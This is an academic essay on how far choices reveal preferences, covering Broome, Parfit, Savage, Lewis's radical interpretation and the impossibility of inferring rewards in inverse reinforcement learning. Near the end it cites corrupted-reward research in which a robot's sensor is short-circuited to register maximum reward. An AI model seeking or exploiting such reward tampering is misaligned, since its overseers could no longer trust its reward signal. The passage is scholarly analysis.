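A moderate Humean can still criticize Herb, because, as Broome notes, moderate Humeans also accept a rule about means and ends. If you prefer the result of one action to the result of another, and have no preference between the actions themselves, you must prefer the first action. The return on Fiat shares does not depend on which other shares Herb turned down, so his choices break this rule if a high return is all he wants, but not if he also dislikes the act of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. We therefore need to know what Herb wants before we can use the rule to show that he is irrational.

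### Properties and relevance

Philip Pettit (1991) traced the problem to how decision theory describes the things people want. In Mamou's account of his view, people want an outcome for its properties, and a single outcome can have some they want and some they don't. If John goes to the cinema tonight, he will see a film he's interested in but disappoint his mother, who hoped to spend the evening with him. Decision theory starts from attitudes to whole outcomes and cannot determine when two outcomes are the same. Pettit concluded that it must rely on folk psychology, our everyday understanding of what motivates people, to determine this.

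Mamou finds this conclusion unsupported, but it fits the examples. People often cite rudeness and cowardice to explain behavior, but hardly ever bus numbers. Appealing to properties rules out little by itself, however, because "made while a multiple of seven goes past" is a property of a cup of coffee, and so is being coftea. What excludes these properties is folk psychology, which has no exact rules.

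Mamou's own answer is that decision theory was never supposed to specify the outcomes. When textbook writers describe bets on the color of a ball and list only the cash prizes, they assume that the gambler cares about money and not about the color. Under what Mamou calls the *relevance claim*, a description of a decision is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice cannot maintain both that "home" is a complete description and that it leaves out his fear of looking like a coward. Once the description is fixed, his preferences are either transitive or not. Determining which description is right requires a separate theory of representation, which does not yet exist. Mamou thinks Broome has made a category mistake, because moderate Humeanism applies only after someone has chosen a description.

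An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how much depends on that earlier stage. They asked people to choose between programs against a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Yet most also preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certain death of 400. The numbers are the same in both choices, so psychologists usually call the reversal inconsistent. As Mamou points out, this assumes that "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same outcome for the person choosing. Someone who cared about the wording itself would be consistent in making both choices.

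Filipović objects that the relevance claim does not solve the emptiness problem. Whether Fiat appears next to Renault or Volkswagen is very relevant to Herb. If an agent's interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how the outcomes rank, a conflict will seldom arise, because whatever led Herb to rank Fiat in two places will also justify treating it as two outcomes. If the theory of representation may overrule him, it takes over the role that Broome gave to justifiers. Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeanism might succeed at the earlier stage of deciding what counts as an outcome, and does not try to answer it there. This seems to protect the moderate Humean only by moving the hard question to that stage.

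### Making Maurice pay

Economists and philosophers often defend transitivity with the *money pump*, a series of trades that takes money from someone with cyclic preferences. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to give up Rome and stay at home. Then someone offers him the mountaineering trip again. Refusing it would be cowardly, so he pays to go, and he is back where he started with less money. Splitting "home" into two outcomes, according to whether he has turned down the mountaineering trip, made his preferences transitive, but he still loses money.

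Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice because the last offer changes staying home after refusing Rome into staying home after refusing mountaineering, which Maurice likes much less. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader hides nothing and knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, so if transitivity has any practical value, it ought to protect people from such a trader.

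A person who foresees a money pump's simple series of trades around a cycle will stop after one trade, as the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, although a rearranged series can still cost him a penny for nothing. Filipović cites a review of more than 100 studies of such inconsistencies, which found no evidence that anyone had been money-pumped. A money pump also needs goods that people can trade, and "home with Rome refused" isn't one. The pump works only on someone who describes the options in the trader's terms, so it cannot show whether the split is legitimate.

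Filipović would rather not split outcomes this way. He suggests describing options as things a person could have whatever the alternatives were, and accepting that people like Maurice can rationally have intransitive preferences. Maurice might, for example, take the first option he finds acceptable, which would also protect him from the money pump. Filipović still allows differences that don't depend on the alternatives, so $100 stolen is a different outcome from $100 received as a gift. His proposal would therefore rule out Herb's split but not the bus clause, since coffee while a number 28 goes past doesn't depend on the alternatives either.

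### Future Tuesday Indifference

The standard philosophical example of a preference that depends on an arbitrary fact comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he does not care at all about those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs that might explain this. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are only a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

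Transitivity does not rule out a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. On a Monday he can rank any two futures by adding up the pain on all days except Tuesdays, and this ranking contains no cycles. But suppose that on Monday he books an agonizing operation for the next day. On Tuesday morning he wants to change to a mild one on Wednesday, and on Wednesday he wants to put it off until the following Tuesday. If the hospital charges for each change, he may keep paying for a long time. This happens because his preferences change with the day, and he could prevent it by making an appointment that he can't cancel.

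Parfit thought the man was irrational, because a pain being on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Broome's remedies lead to the same verdict. Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a person's reasons depend on the facts and on what he himself values, and that no independent standard can show that his values are mistaken. On this view, if the man's attitudes were fully coherent, he would have no reason to worry about pain next Tuesday. Street argued that he seems so obviously irrational partly because we picture an ordinary human being with a strange quirk. The irrationality is much less obvious once we try to imagine in detail a creature who really was indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays.

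Street's point matters for inferring preferences from behavior even if Parfit was right about rationality. This man does care about Tuesdays, so a utility function with a Tuesday clause would not be gerrymandered in his case. An observer who ruled out that clause as irrational would misread his preferences and might book his operation for a Wednesday. A preference that depends on the calendar isn't necessarily strange, either. Hardly anyone is puzzled by someone who keeps the Sabbath and won't work on Saturdays. Parfit's example does support the weaker rule that an observer should want strong evidence before concluding that someone is indifferent to future Tuesdays, because such people must be extremely rare.

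### What an outside observer could use

Dreier's test is hard for an observer to apply. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome uses a definition common in economics, on which a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when offered both. By that definition, nobody can find out whether Maurice prefers staying home after refusing Rome to going mountaineering, because the choice is impossible. An observer could ask him, but he may not know, or he may invent a preference that makes him look consistent.

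In a similar example from the textbook, a mother has one treat to give to either Abbie or Ben. She would rather toss a coin than give it directly to either child, because a toss is fairer. As with Nora's coin toss over tea and coffee, a utility function fits this preference only if winning the treat by chance and getting it directly count as different outcomes. We usually measure how much she values an outcome by comparing it with lotteries over other outcomes. But a lottery cannot have "Abbie gets the treat directly" and "Ben gets the treat directly" as its prizes, since whoever wins would get the treat by chance. So separating the outcomes this way makes her choices consistent, but it also removes some of the comparisons we would need to measure how much she values each outcome.

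An observer who finds a real inconsistency in someone's choices still cannot tell from the choices alone where the mistake is. Suppose someone picks x over y, y over z, and z over x. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) point out in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that an economist who wants to correct her must know which of the three preferences is wrong, and to know that he must find an error in how she formed it.

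Their main example is Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory. Over lunch in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers broke one of his own axioms. The textbook has a version with 80 red balls, 19 green ones and 1 blue one in an urn:

| Gamble | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
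| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. But A and B differ in the same way as C and D, since a red ball pays the same whichever gamble in the pair one chooses. No utility function on amounts of money fits both preferences. One can defend them by treating £0 as two different outcomes, because winning nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 is more frustrating than winning nothing in a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. Savage instead thought the problem over, reversed one of his preferences, and wrote that he had corrected an error. Someone else could make the same choices Savage first made at lunch and stand by them because of the frustration. An observer who saw only those choices could not tell the two people apart.

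Broome's test does not depend on impossible choices, but it requires a theory of what gives people reasons, which is controversial. It also requires facts about the particular person. For example, a bus number would give Nora a reason to want coffee if she and her daughter had their game about sevens, though it gives most people no such reason.

In practice, observers rely on what they already know about people. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a world chess tournament, where we can safely assume that the players want to win and know where the pieces are. David Lewis's principles of charity turn such assumptions into general rules for interpreting anyone. Without them, we couldn't call a move a blunder, because a player who walks into checkmate may have wanted to lose in exactly that position.

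## Can principles for interpreting beliefs and desires settle what an agent wants?

If Nora takes an umbrella on a cloudy morning, she may expect rain, or she may think rain unlikely but hate getting wet. Her choice depends on both her beliefs and her desires, so an observer who is wrong about what she believes may also be wrong about what she wants. Decision theorists have proved theorems that recover both from choices, but only with an assumption about desires that no choice can confirm. Lewis's principles of charity make assumptions of this kind explicit, and philosophers disagree about whether these are enough to settle what an agent wants.

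### Reading beliefs from bets

A *representation theorem*, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, derives utilities from preferences. Their theorem takes probabilities as given, but Savage's 1954 theorem derives those from preferences too. As Bradley explains in *Decision Theory* (2014), Savage distinguished *states* (ways the world might turn out) from *consequences* (what the person cares about). An *act* produces some consequence in each state.

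Suppose Nora likes tea better than water. We let her choose between getting tea if it rains tomorrow and water if it doesn't, or getting water if it rains and tea if it doesn't. If she chooses the first option, she presumably thinks rain is more likely than not. We can narrow down how likely she thinks rain is by using similar choices to compare it with many other events, such as runs of coin tosses. Savage proved that if her preferences satisfy his axioms, only one probability function fits all these comparisons.

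But perhaps Nora expects a dry day and chooses to get the tea if it rains because she enjoys tea much more in wet weather. Savage's method rules out this explanation by assuming *state-independence*, which means that a consequence has the same value in every state.

Part of this assumption can be tested. One of Savage's axioms requires a person who prefers £100 to a case of wine to prefer the £100 in every state she thinks possible. Bradley objects that he would rather have the wine if inflation were high. Under another axiom, the event she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Nora violates it if she would rather bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella, but on a dry day when the prize is sun cream. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, showed that their state-dependent model keeps Savage's axioms except this last one.

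One could answer Bradley by describing the consequence more fully, as "£100 while inflation is low". But Savage's theorem also assumes that the person has preferences between all possible acts, which are assignments of consequences to states. One such act would give her "£100 while inflation is low" in a state where inflation is high, which is impossible. Robert Aumann raised this kind of objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts need not be available, because they work like "construction lines in geometry". He also replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience. Bradley finds this unpersuasive, since even the value of an experience can depend on the state. For example, Bradley generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not when a close friend has just died.

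### The same bets with different beliefs

Without state-independence, a change in beliefs can exactly cancel a change in desires. Let p(s) be the probability of state s, and let u(s, c) be the utility of consequence c in that state. An act f that produces f(s) in state s has the expected utility

Σ p(s) × u(s, f(s)).

Now take any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s):

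v(s, c) = [p(s)/q(s)] × u(s, c).

In every state, q(s) × v(s, c) equals p(s) × u(s, c), because the q's cancel. Every act therefore has the same expected utility as before, so the agent makes the same choices.

Suppose Nora thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and values tea at 10, coffee at 4 and water at 0. We can instead say that she gives rain a probability of 0.8, if we multiply her utilities by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the rain and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in dry weather:

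| | 50–50 reading | 80–20 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of tea, coffee, water in rain | 10, 4, 0 | 6.25, 2.5, 0 |
| Utility of tea, coffee, water when dry | 10, 4, 0 | 25, 10, 0 |
| Expected utility: tea if rain, water if dry | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility: water if rain, tea if dry | 5 | 5 |
| Expected utility: coffee either way | 4 | 4 |

On the 80–20 reading, Nora expects rain but cares four times as much about her drinks on dry days. She can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. By his theorem, only one probability function fits her choices if her utilities don't depend on the state, but we can't tell from her choices whether that condition holds. Bradley concludes that once utilities may vary with the state, the choice of probabilities is arbitrary, and there is no reason to think those probabilities measure her beliefs.

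Giving Nora further evidence doesn't help distinguish the two readings. Suppose she hears a forecast that is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Her probability of rain rises to 75 percent on the 50–50 reading and to about 92 percent on the 80–20 reading. Each option's expected utility on one reading is still a multiple of its expected utility on the other, and the multiple is the same for every option, so her predicted choices are the same on both readings.

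The two readings imply different ways to help her. A friend who knows that the true chance of rain is 50 percent might arrange for Nora to have tea only if it rains, or only if it's dry. The two arrangements are equally good for her on the 50–50 reading, but on the 80–20 reading tea only if it's dry is much better, with an expected utility of 12.5 rather than 3.125.

An observer can hide a bus clause in the same way. He could say that drinks matter four times as much to Nora when a bus whose number is a multiple of seven goes past, then compensate by lowering the probability he says she gives to such buses. This clause makes no difference to any bet, whereas the original bus clause at least predicted coffee on certain mornings.

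### Which unit holds its value?

In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) trace such conflicts to the choice of which acts count as constant. For example, suppose a trader is betting small sums on an election between the Reds and the Blues. Everyone knows that a foreign currency, the crown, will be worth £4 if the Reds win and £1 if the Blues win. The trader is indifferent between winning £4 on the Reds and winning £4 on the Blues.

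An observer who keeps accounts in pounds concludes that the trader thinks the parties equally likely to win. An observer who keeps accounts in crowns sees that the trader values one crown if the Reds win the same as four crowns if the Blues win. If a crown is equally valuable whoever wins, the trader must think the Reds four times as likely to win, with probabilities of 0.8 for the Reds and 0.2 for the Blues. Both observers have used Savage's method correctly, and each has found a different "unique" probability.

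State-independence is in this sense a convention about units. We may have good reason to choose pounds if the trader lives and shops in Britain, but his bets don't reveal that he does. Even then, a pound may matter more to him if the Blues win and he loses his job. Statisticians face the same choice of units. In *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2011) discuss how the currency in which losses are paid can affect the ranking of decisions.

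Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind showed in 1983 that preferences under hypothetical probabilities can separate beliefs from desires. We could ask Nora what she would choose if the chance of rain were known to be 50 percent. If the 80–20 reading is true, she would rather have her tea on a dry day, for the same reason her friend would choose that for her. Schervish and colleagues prove a similar theorem using imaginary acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state, so no prize needs to have a constant value. But an experimenter can't control the weather, so Nora has to imagine the situation and report her preference, as Maurice had to in Dreier's test. This goes beyond observing her choices.

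The two readings seem to describe different states of mind, rather than one state in different notation, as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that representations which yield the same preferences need not be psychologically equivalent. This seems right in Nora's case, because a dry day would surprise her more if she had expected rain.

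### Interpreting Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his history, the particles that compose him and how he would react in other circumstances. From these facts alone, the observer must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis used this thought experiment to ask how the physical facts determine the mental ones, not to propose a practical method.

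Lewis listed six principles, several of them about language. Two matter most for beliefs and desires:

- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for his behavior. If his arm goes up, we should give him beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea, which Lewis hoped to spell out as maximizing expected utility.
- *Charity*: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to. We have to judge this by our own opinions, since, as Lewis remarked, we would hardly do better to go by opinions we don't hold.

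Lewis preferred a version of charity that attributes to Karl roughly our way of learning from evidence and roughly our basic values, and then allows for the life he has led. We should attribute mistaken beliefs to someone with misleading evidence, and training may have taught Karl to like raw eel. A cruder version of charity would miss such differences because it would attribute all our own beliefs and desires to Karl.

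Rationalization alone excludes very little. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, discusses J. Robert G. Williams's example of an *option-fatalist*, who is always certain that she has only one option, the one she goes on to take. Whatever she wants, her behavior is then the best option she believes she has. The example is like the restating reward, except that the contrivance is in her beliefs instead of her desires. Elliott replies that nobody with reasonable starting beliefs and a normal life would come to think this way.

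We can also use charity to choose between the two readings of Nora's bets. If she has lived for years in a town where it rains every other day, she probably thinks the chance of rain is about one half. But then we need charity to work out her beliefs, whereas Savage's theorem seemed to let us do that from her bets alone.

### Mud, Mondays and grue

Lewis argued in 1983 that Karl's behavior and evidence would leave his attitudes badly underdetermined, even if we counted what he would do after any evidence he might receive. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through an example with three possible worlds that are alike in everything Karl will ever observe or do, and might differ only in what happens in some distant galaxy.

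| World | Ordinary probability | Ordinary value | Twisted probability | Twisted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Both versions give the three worlds a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average value of 7. Karl can't choose between these worlds through any act, and no evidence distinguishes them, so both versions always predict the same behavior. Yet the ordinary Karl thinks world 3 is the most likely and the best of the three, while the twisted Karl is sure it isn't real and would like it least.

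Lewis's remedy was to add presumptions about what people are likely to believe and want, which apply before we look at a particular person's behavior. He held that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. But Karl might well want mud as a means to something else, such as treating a bee sting. If he keeps reaching for the mud, we should look for a belief that makes sense of this before we conclude that he wants mud for its own sake.

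Lewis also held that we should not interpret people as expecting unexamined emeralds to be grue. Elliott reports that one of Lewis's examples of a contrived desire is to live a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The Monday clause would not affect how a man born on a Tuesday looks after himself, so we could never refute it by watching him. We can still rule it out if we presume that people do not have such contrived beliefs and desires.

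Lewis's presumption also applies to Nora's bus clause, but facts about her life can defeat it, for instance if she and her daughter have their game about sevens. Broome's remedies would also exclude the clause, but on the ground that the preference is irrational. Lewis's presumption instead limits which preferences we should attribute to a person, so it more easily allows that a man could really be indifferent to future Tuesdays.

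### How much does naturalness do?

Lewis described the preference for green over grue in terms of *naturalness*, a ranking of properties that he also used in metaphysics. Roughly, things that share a natural property are objectively alike, which need not be true of things that share a contrived one. Many philosophers interpreted him as claiming that a word refers to the most natural property that fits how people use it.

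Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues that the connection between naturalness and meaning is much less direct. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe. Under the principle of charity, we attribute reasonable beliefs to people, and those beliefs help determine what their words mean. Weatherson also doubts that this is the kind of naturalness metaphysicians need. We generalize easily about colors, although colors have little place in the fundamental laws of nature. And sharing the property "being in a world where all emeralds are green" doesn't make things alike, since every object in such a world has it.

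Schwarz (2004), in *Lewis on Indeterminacy and Meaning Constraints*, points out that naturalness is only one of many constraints in Lewis's theory, and that many of the others concern causes. For example, a state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Schwarz also doubts that much indeterminacy would remain if we considered all the actual and possible people who could be in the same mental state as Karl. Some of them would surely face a situation where believing that grass is green leads to different behavior from believing that it is grue. Elliott goes further and says the attention to naturalness is mostly a distraction.

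Weatherson's reading seems more useful for excluding gerrymandered desires. Tea doesn't appear in fundamental physics, so a ranking based on physics would do little to separate tea from coftea. We need a judgment about what people can reasonably want. But then calling tea more natural than coftea states part of that judgment and doesn't independently support it.

### The trilemma

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that existing decision theories cannot give Lewis's observer what he needs. They call the agent Karla. The observer must start from facts that don't already mention her beliefs or desires, and must end with the one correct account of them. Every representation theorem they consider has at least one of these problems:

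- *Underdetermination*: incompatible sets of beliefs fit Karla's preferences equally well.
- *Inapplicability*: the theorem demands more of her preferences than any real person could meet.
- *Inaccessibility*: the theorem needs preferences or beliefs that the observer could not learn from the physical facts.

Underdetermination affects the theorem that impressed Lewis, which Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In Jeffrey's theory, people prefer one proposition to another when it would be more welcome news. Suppose Karla especially likes London in the snow. She considers two propositions: that it will snow in London and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen and she will have a successful career. The numbers below are illustrative, and 0 is the value of learning nothing new.

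| | Belief in London | Value of London | Belief in Copenhagen | Value of Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen likelier | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| London likelier | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.18 |

To get the lower row, we multiply each probability by 1 + v/2, where v is the proposition's value in the upper row, and divide v by the same amount. If every value is above −2, we can do this to every proposition and the probabilities will still add up properly and Karla's preferences will stay in the same order. So we can't tell from her preferences which proposition she thinks is more likely. The order of the probabilities can flip only because she values the two propositions differently. The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for her, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such preferences, or need them to have beliefs.

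Savage's theorem gives unique probabilities if we assume state-independence, but it doesn't apply to real people. It requires *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two of these are enough, provided they are not equally good. But if Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, the theorem still requires an act with the same consequence whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. She may have no preferences about an act she considers impossible.

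Constant acts become less plausible as we describe outcomes more finely. As Elliott points out, someone who cares about only two or three things may well have acts that guarantee each of them, but most people care about far more. In Bradley's example of life insurance, a payout has a different value to him if he is alive than if he is dead, so state-independence requires us to treat "payout and dead" as a separate consequence. But no act can produce that consequence in a state where he is alive.

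The bus clause raises the same difficulty. If the consequences are only "tea" and "coffee" and the bus number is part of the state, Nora violates state-independence if she prefers coffee only when the number of the passing bus is a multiple of seven. If we add the bus number to the consequence, she no longer violates it, but Savage's theorem then requires an act that gives her "coffee while a 28 goes past" when the bus is a 27. So the theorem rules out the bus clause only if we have already decided to leave bus numbers out of the consequences.

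Having to decide how to describe outcomes also makes the theory inaccessible. The modeler constructs Savage's states, consequences and acts, and Karla may divide up her situation differently. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the observer cannot tell from the physical facts whether the acts in his model match the ones she thinks are open to her.

Attempts to repair Jeffrey's theory also rely on facts that are inaccessible to the observer. James Joyce added facts about which of two propositions a person finds more likely, but these are among the facts the observer is trying to discover. Bradley added preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer, but no choice between meals would show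 which conditional she prefers.

### What a Lewisian can say

Elliott's main reply is that Lewis never relied on representation theorems to determine an agent's beliefs and desires. These theorems show that preferences are enough to determine both under demanding conditions. Lewis did not need preferences to be enough, because he also used Karl's evidence and presumptions about what is reasonable. He also did not think people were ideally rational. In his view, everyday psychology expects people to mostly make sense but also to make mistakes.

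Elliott also doubts that an observer can read preferences directly from choices. Karl is cycling along a path when another cyclist comes toward him in his lane. He would most like to change lanes, next to carry on and let the other cyclist go around him, and least of all to stop. To find out how he ranks the last two options, we might prevent him from changing lanes and see what he does. But if Karl discovers that he can't change lanes, he may suspect that the other cyclist can't either, and stop. He would then choose stopping over carrying on, the reverse of his actual preference, because removing an option also gave him new information.

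Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate an appeal to charity, but object that to apply it the observer would have to know how Karla interprets her evidence and what she believed before she had any. Naturalness doesn't help either, because the belief that snow is likelier in London is no more grue-like than the belief that it is likelier in Copenhagen. Elliott answers that Lewis's observer can work out Karla's experiences, beliefs, desires and options all at once rather than in order, looking for the combination that best fits the causes and effects of her states.

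This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't guarantee a single solution. If Karla has seen ordinary weather records, charity favors interpreting her as thinking snow is more likely in Copenhagen, but that interpretation could be wrong if she is unusual. Lewis took it on faith that anyone who proved there were two perfect solutions would have proved "that we have not yet found all the constraints". Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think it is foolhardy to expect that we will find the missing constraints. Elliott grants that Lewis only sketched his principles.

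A Lewisian can also accept some indeterminacy. In postscripts to the 1974 paper, published in his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), Lewis said that if several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. That seems right for someone with confused desires, but it is harder to accept for Karla, who may have a definite opinion about where snow is more likely.

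In the same postscripts, Lewis corrected what he had come to see as an overly individualistic approach. He compared Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In calculators of that model, a certain physical state means that a particular number is stored in register 17. A defective calculator in that state also has the number in register 17, even if the fault stops it from using the number properly. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, even if that state leads him to behave strangely.

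This lets the observer say that Nora wanted tea on a morning when she made coffee, since her state may be one that usually leads people to make tea. It helps much less with mistakes that nearly everyone makes, because the state's usual effects then include the mistake. To call such behavior a mistake, the observer has to rely on the expectation that people are only roughly rational, and Lewis left open how rational they are expected to be.

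## Can behavior alone separate what an agent wants from how well it plans?

Lewis assumed that the person being observed is roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption and asked what an observer could learn about a person's wants from knowing everything she would ever do. They concluded that he could learn nothing, because every reward function fits every pattern of behavior under some account of the person's mistakes. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*, a proof that no method works on every possible problem, so any success depends on assumptions. The proof takes one line, and the result is a problem for machines that try to help people by inferring what they want from their behavior.

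### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person acting in an environment specified without a reward function, because the observer is trying to infer the reward. The candidate reward functions R are all those that assign each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The person's policy π picks one action in each state. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so he can already predict everything she will do.

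The planner p turns any reward into a policy, including rewards Nora doesn't have. For example, a planner that models her slips implies that she sometimes makes coffee when she prefers tea, and also that she would sometimes make tea if she preferred coffee. The observer sees only the policy that the planner produces from her actual reward. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with her behavior if p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

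For every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward, including R.

The theorem also includes the claim that if a planner can produce π, some reward leads it to produce π, which is true by definition. But not every planner can produce every policy, so an observer who assumes a particular planner usually learns something about the reward. For example, if he assumes that Nora never errs, he can conclude that she wanted each coffee. Without an assumption about the planner, her behavior restricts only which planners can go with which rewards, and any reward remains possible.

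*Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), an earlier draft of the paper, applies this to work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred simulated agents' restaurant preferences from the routes they walked. Their method considered only six planners, none of them perverse, so its success is not surprising. Even so, some of its conclusions took the form "either the agent's choices are very noisy or it fails to foresee its own temptations".

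Every IRL method must therefore assume something about the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption a behavioral model. They point out that a complete model of how people's preferences lead to their behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science, so any model in use will be partly wrong.

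Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to Hume's argument that we can't deduce what ought to be from facts about what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what Nora wants is plausibly a fact about her, and the theorem shows only that we can't deduce it from her behavior.

### Three pairs that fit anyone

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy and are easy to construct from it:

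- The *indifferent planner* returns π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything.
- The *greedy planner* takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is the restating reward R_π.
- The *anti-greedy planner* takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −R_π.

Suppose Nora makes tea when rested and coffee when half asleep. The table shows whether each pair fits this policy. It also includes the ordinary explanation, that she likes tea and reaches for the wrong jar when half asleep.

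| Planner and reward | Rested: reward for tea, coffee | Planner's choice | Half asleep: reward for tea, coffee | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs when half asleep; likes tea | 1, 0 | Tea | 1, 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent; zero reward | 0, 0 | Tea | 0, 0 | Coffee |
| Greedy; restating reward | 1, 0 | Tea | 0, 1 | Coffee |
| Anti-greedy; negative restating reward | −1, 0 | Tea | 0, −1 | Coffee |

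The pairs make identical predictions, but how a friend should help Nora depends on which pair is right. If Nora likes tea, he should stop her from making coffee when she is half asleep. If her reward is always zero, nothing he does matters to her. If the greedy pair is right, he should leave her alone, and if the anti-greedy pair is right, he should stop her from making whatever she is about to make.

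The perverse Nora who loathes tea also fits the behavior. She makes the drink she likes less when rested and the one she prefers only when half asleep. Every explanation has an opposite like this. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward what p does with its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) produces the observed behavior π, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so (−p, −R) fits too.

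Allowing for random choices doesn't remove the problem. Many IRL researchers assume that people are *noisily rational*, choosing each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can then set the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, and this reward always fits the person's behavior perfectly. If Nora makes tea four mornings in five and coffee on the rest, tea gets a reward of ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and coffee gets ln 0.2, or about −1.61. Taking the exponential of these rewards gives back the original probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2.

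A commenter on the post *Reward learning summary* proposed favoring planners that would score well on randomly chosen rewards, since evolution would presumably favor them too. This would count against the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward, and even more against the anti-greedy planner. But a greedy planner would do reasonably well, so the proposal excludes the restating reward only if we also assume something about rewards.

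### How badly could an assistant do?

An assistant that cannot find out what Nora wants might still try to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann respond to this idea with a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines that receive a faulty reward signal. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor, so the robot registers the maximum reward. If the robot distrusts this signal and bakes cakes instead, it may be giving up a real reward for a false one. Without some assumption about the faults, it cannot tell which reward is real. An observer who doesn't know an agent's planner has the same problem, because the planner could turn any reward into any behavior.

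The theorem concerns *regret*, the value lost by following one policy when the best was available. Let V(π, R) be the total reward that policy π can expect under R, and let V*(R) be the highest total that any policy can expect. Then

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

By the theorem, whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

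The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Changing the sign of the reward changes the sign of every total, so V(π, −R) = −V(π, R). If we add the two regrets, these terms cancel:

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst totals under R, because the best total under −R is the worst total under R with its sign changed. The gap doesn't depend on what the assistant does, and it is also the largest regret any policy can have under R. The assistant's regrets under R and −R add up to this gap, so at least one of them is at least half of it. Choosing the R with the widest gap completes the proof.

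Suppose an assistant makes Nora's drink for ten mornings, and she gets either 1 for each tea and −1 for each coffee, or the reverse. Her total can range from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. An assistant that always makes tea has a regret of 0 if she likes tea and 20 if she dislikes it. An assistant that tosses a coin each morning has an expected regret of 10 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an agent does best by alternating between two states, losing half the attainable value whichever state is valuable.

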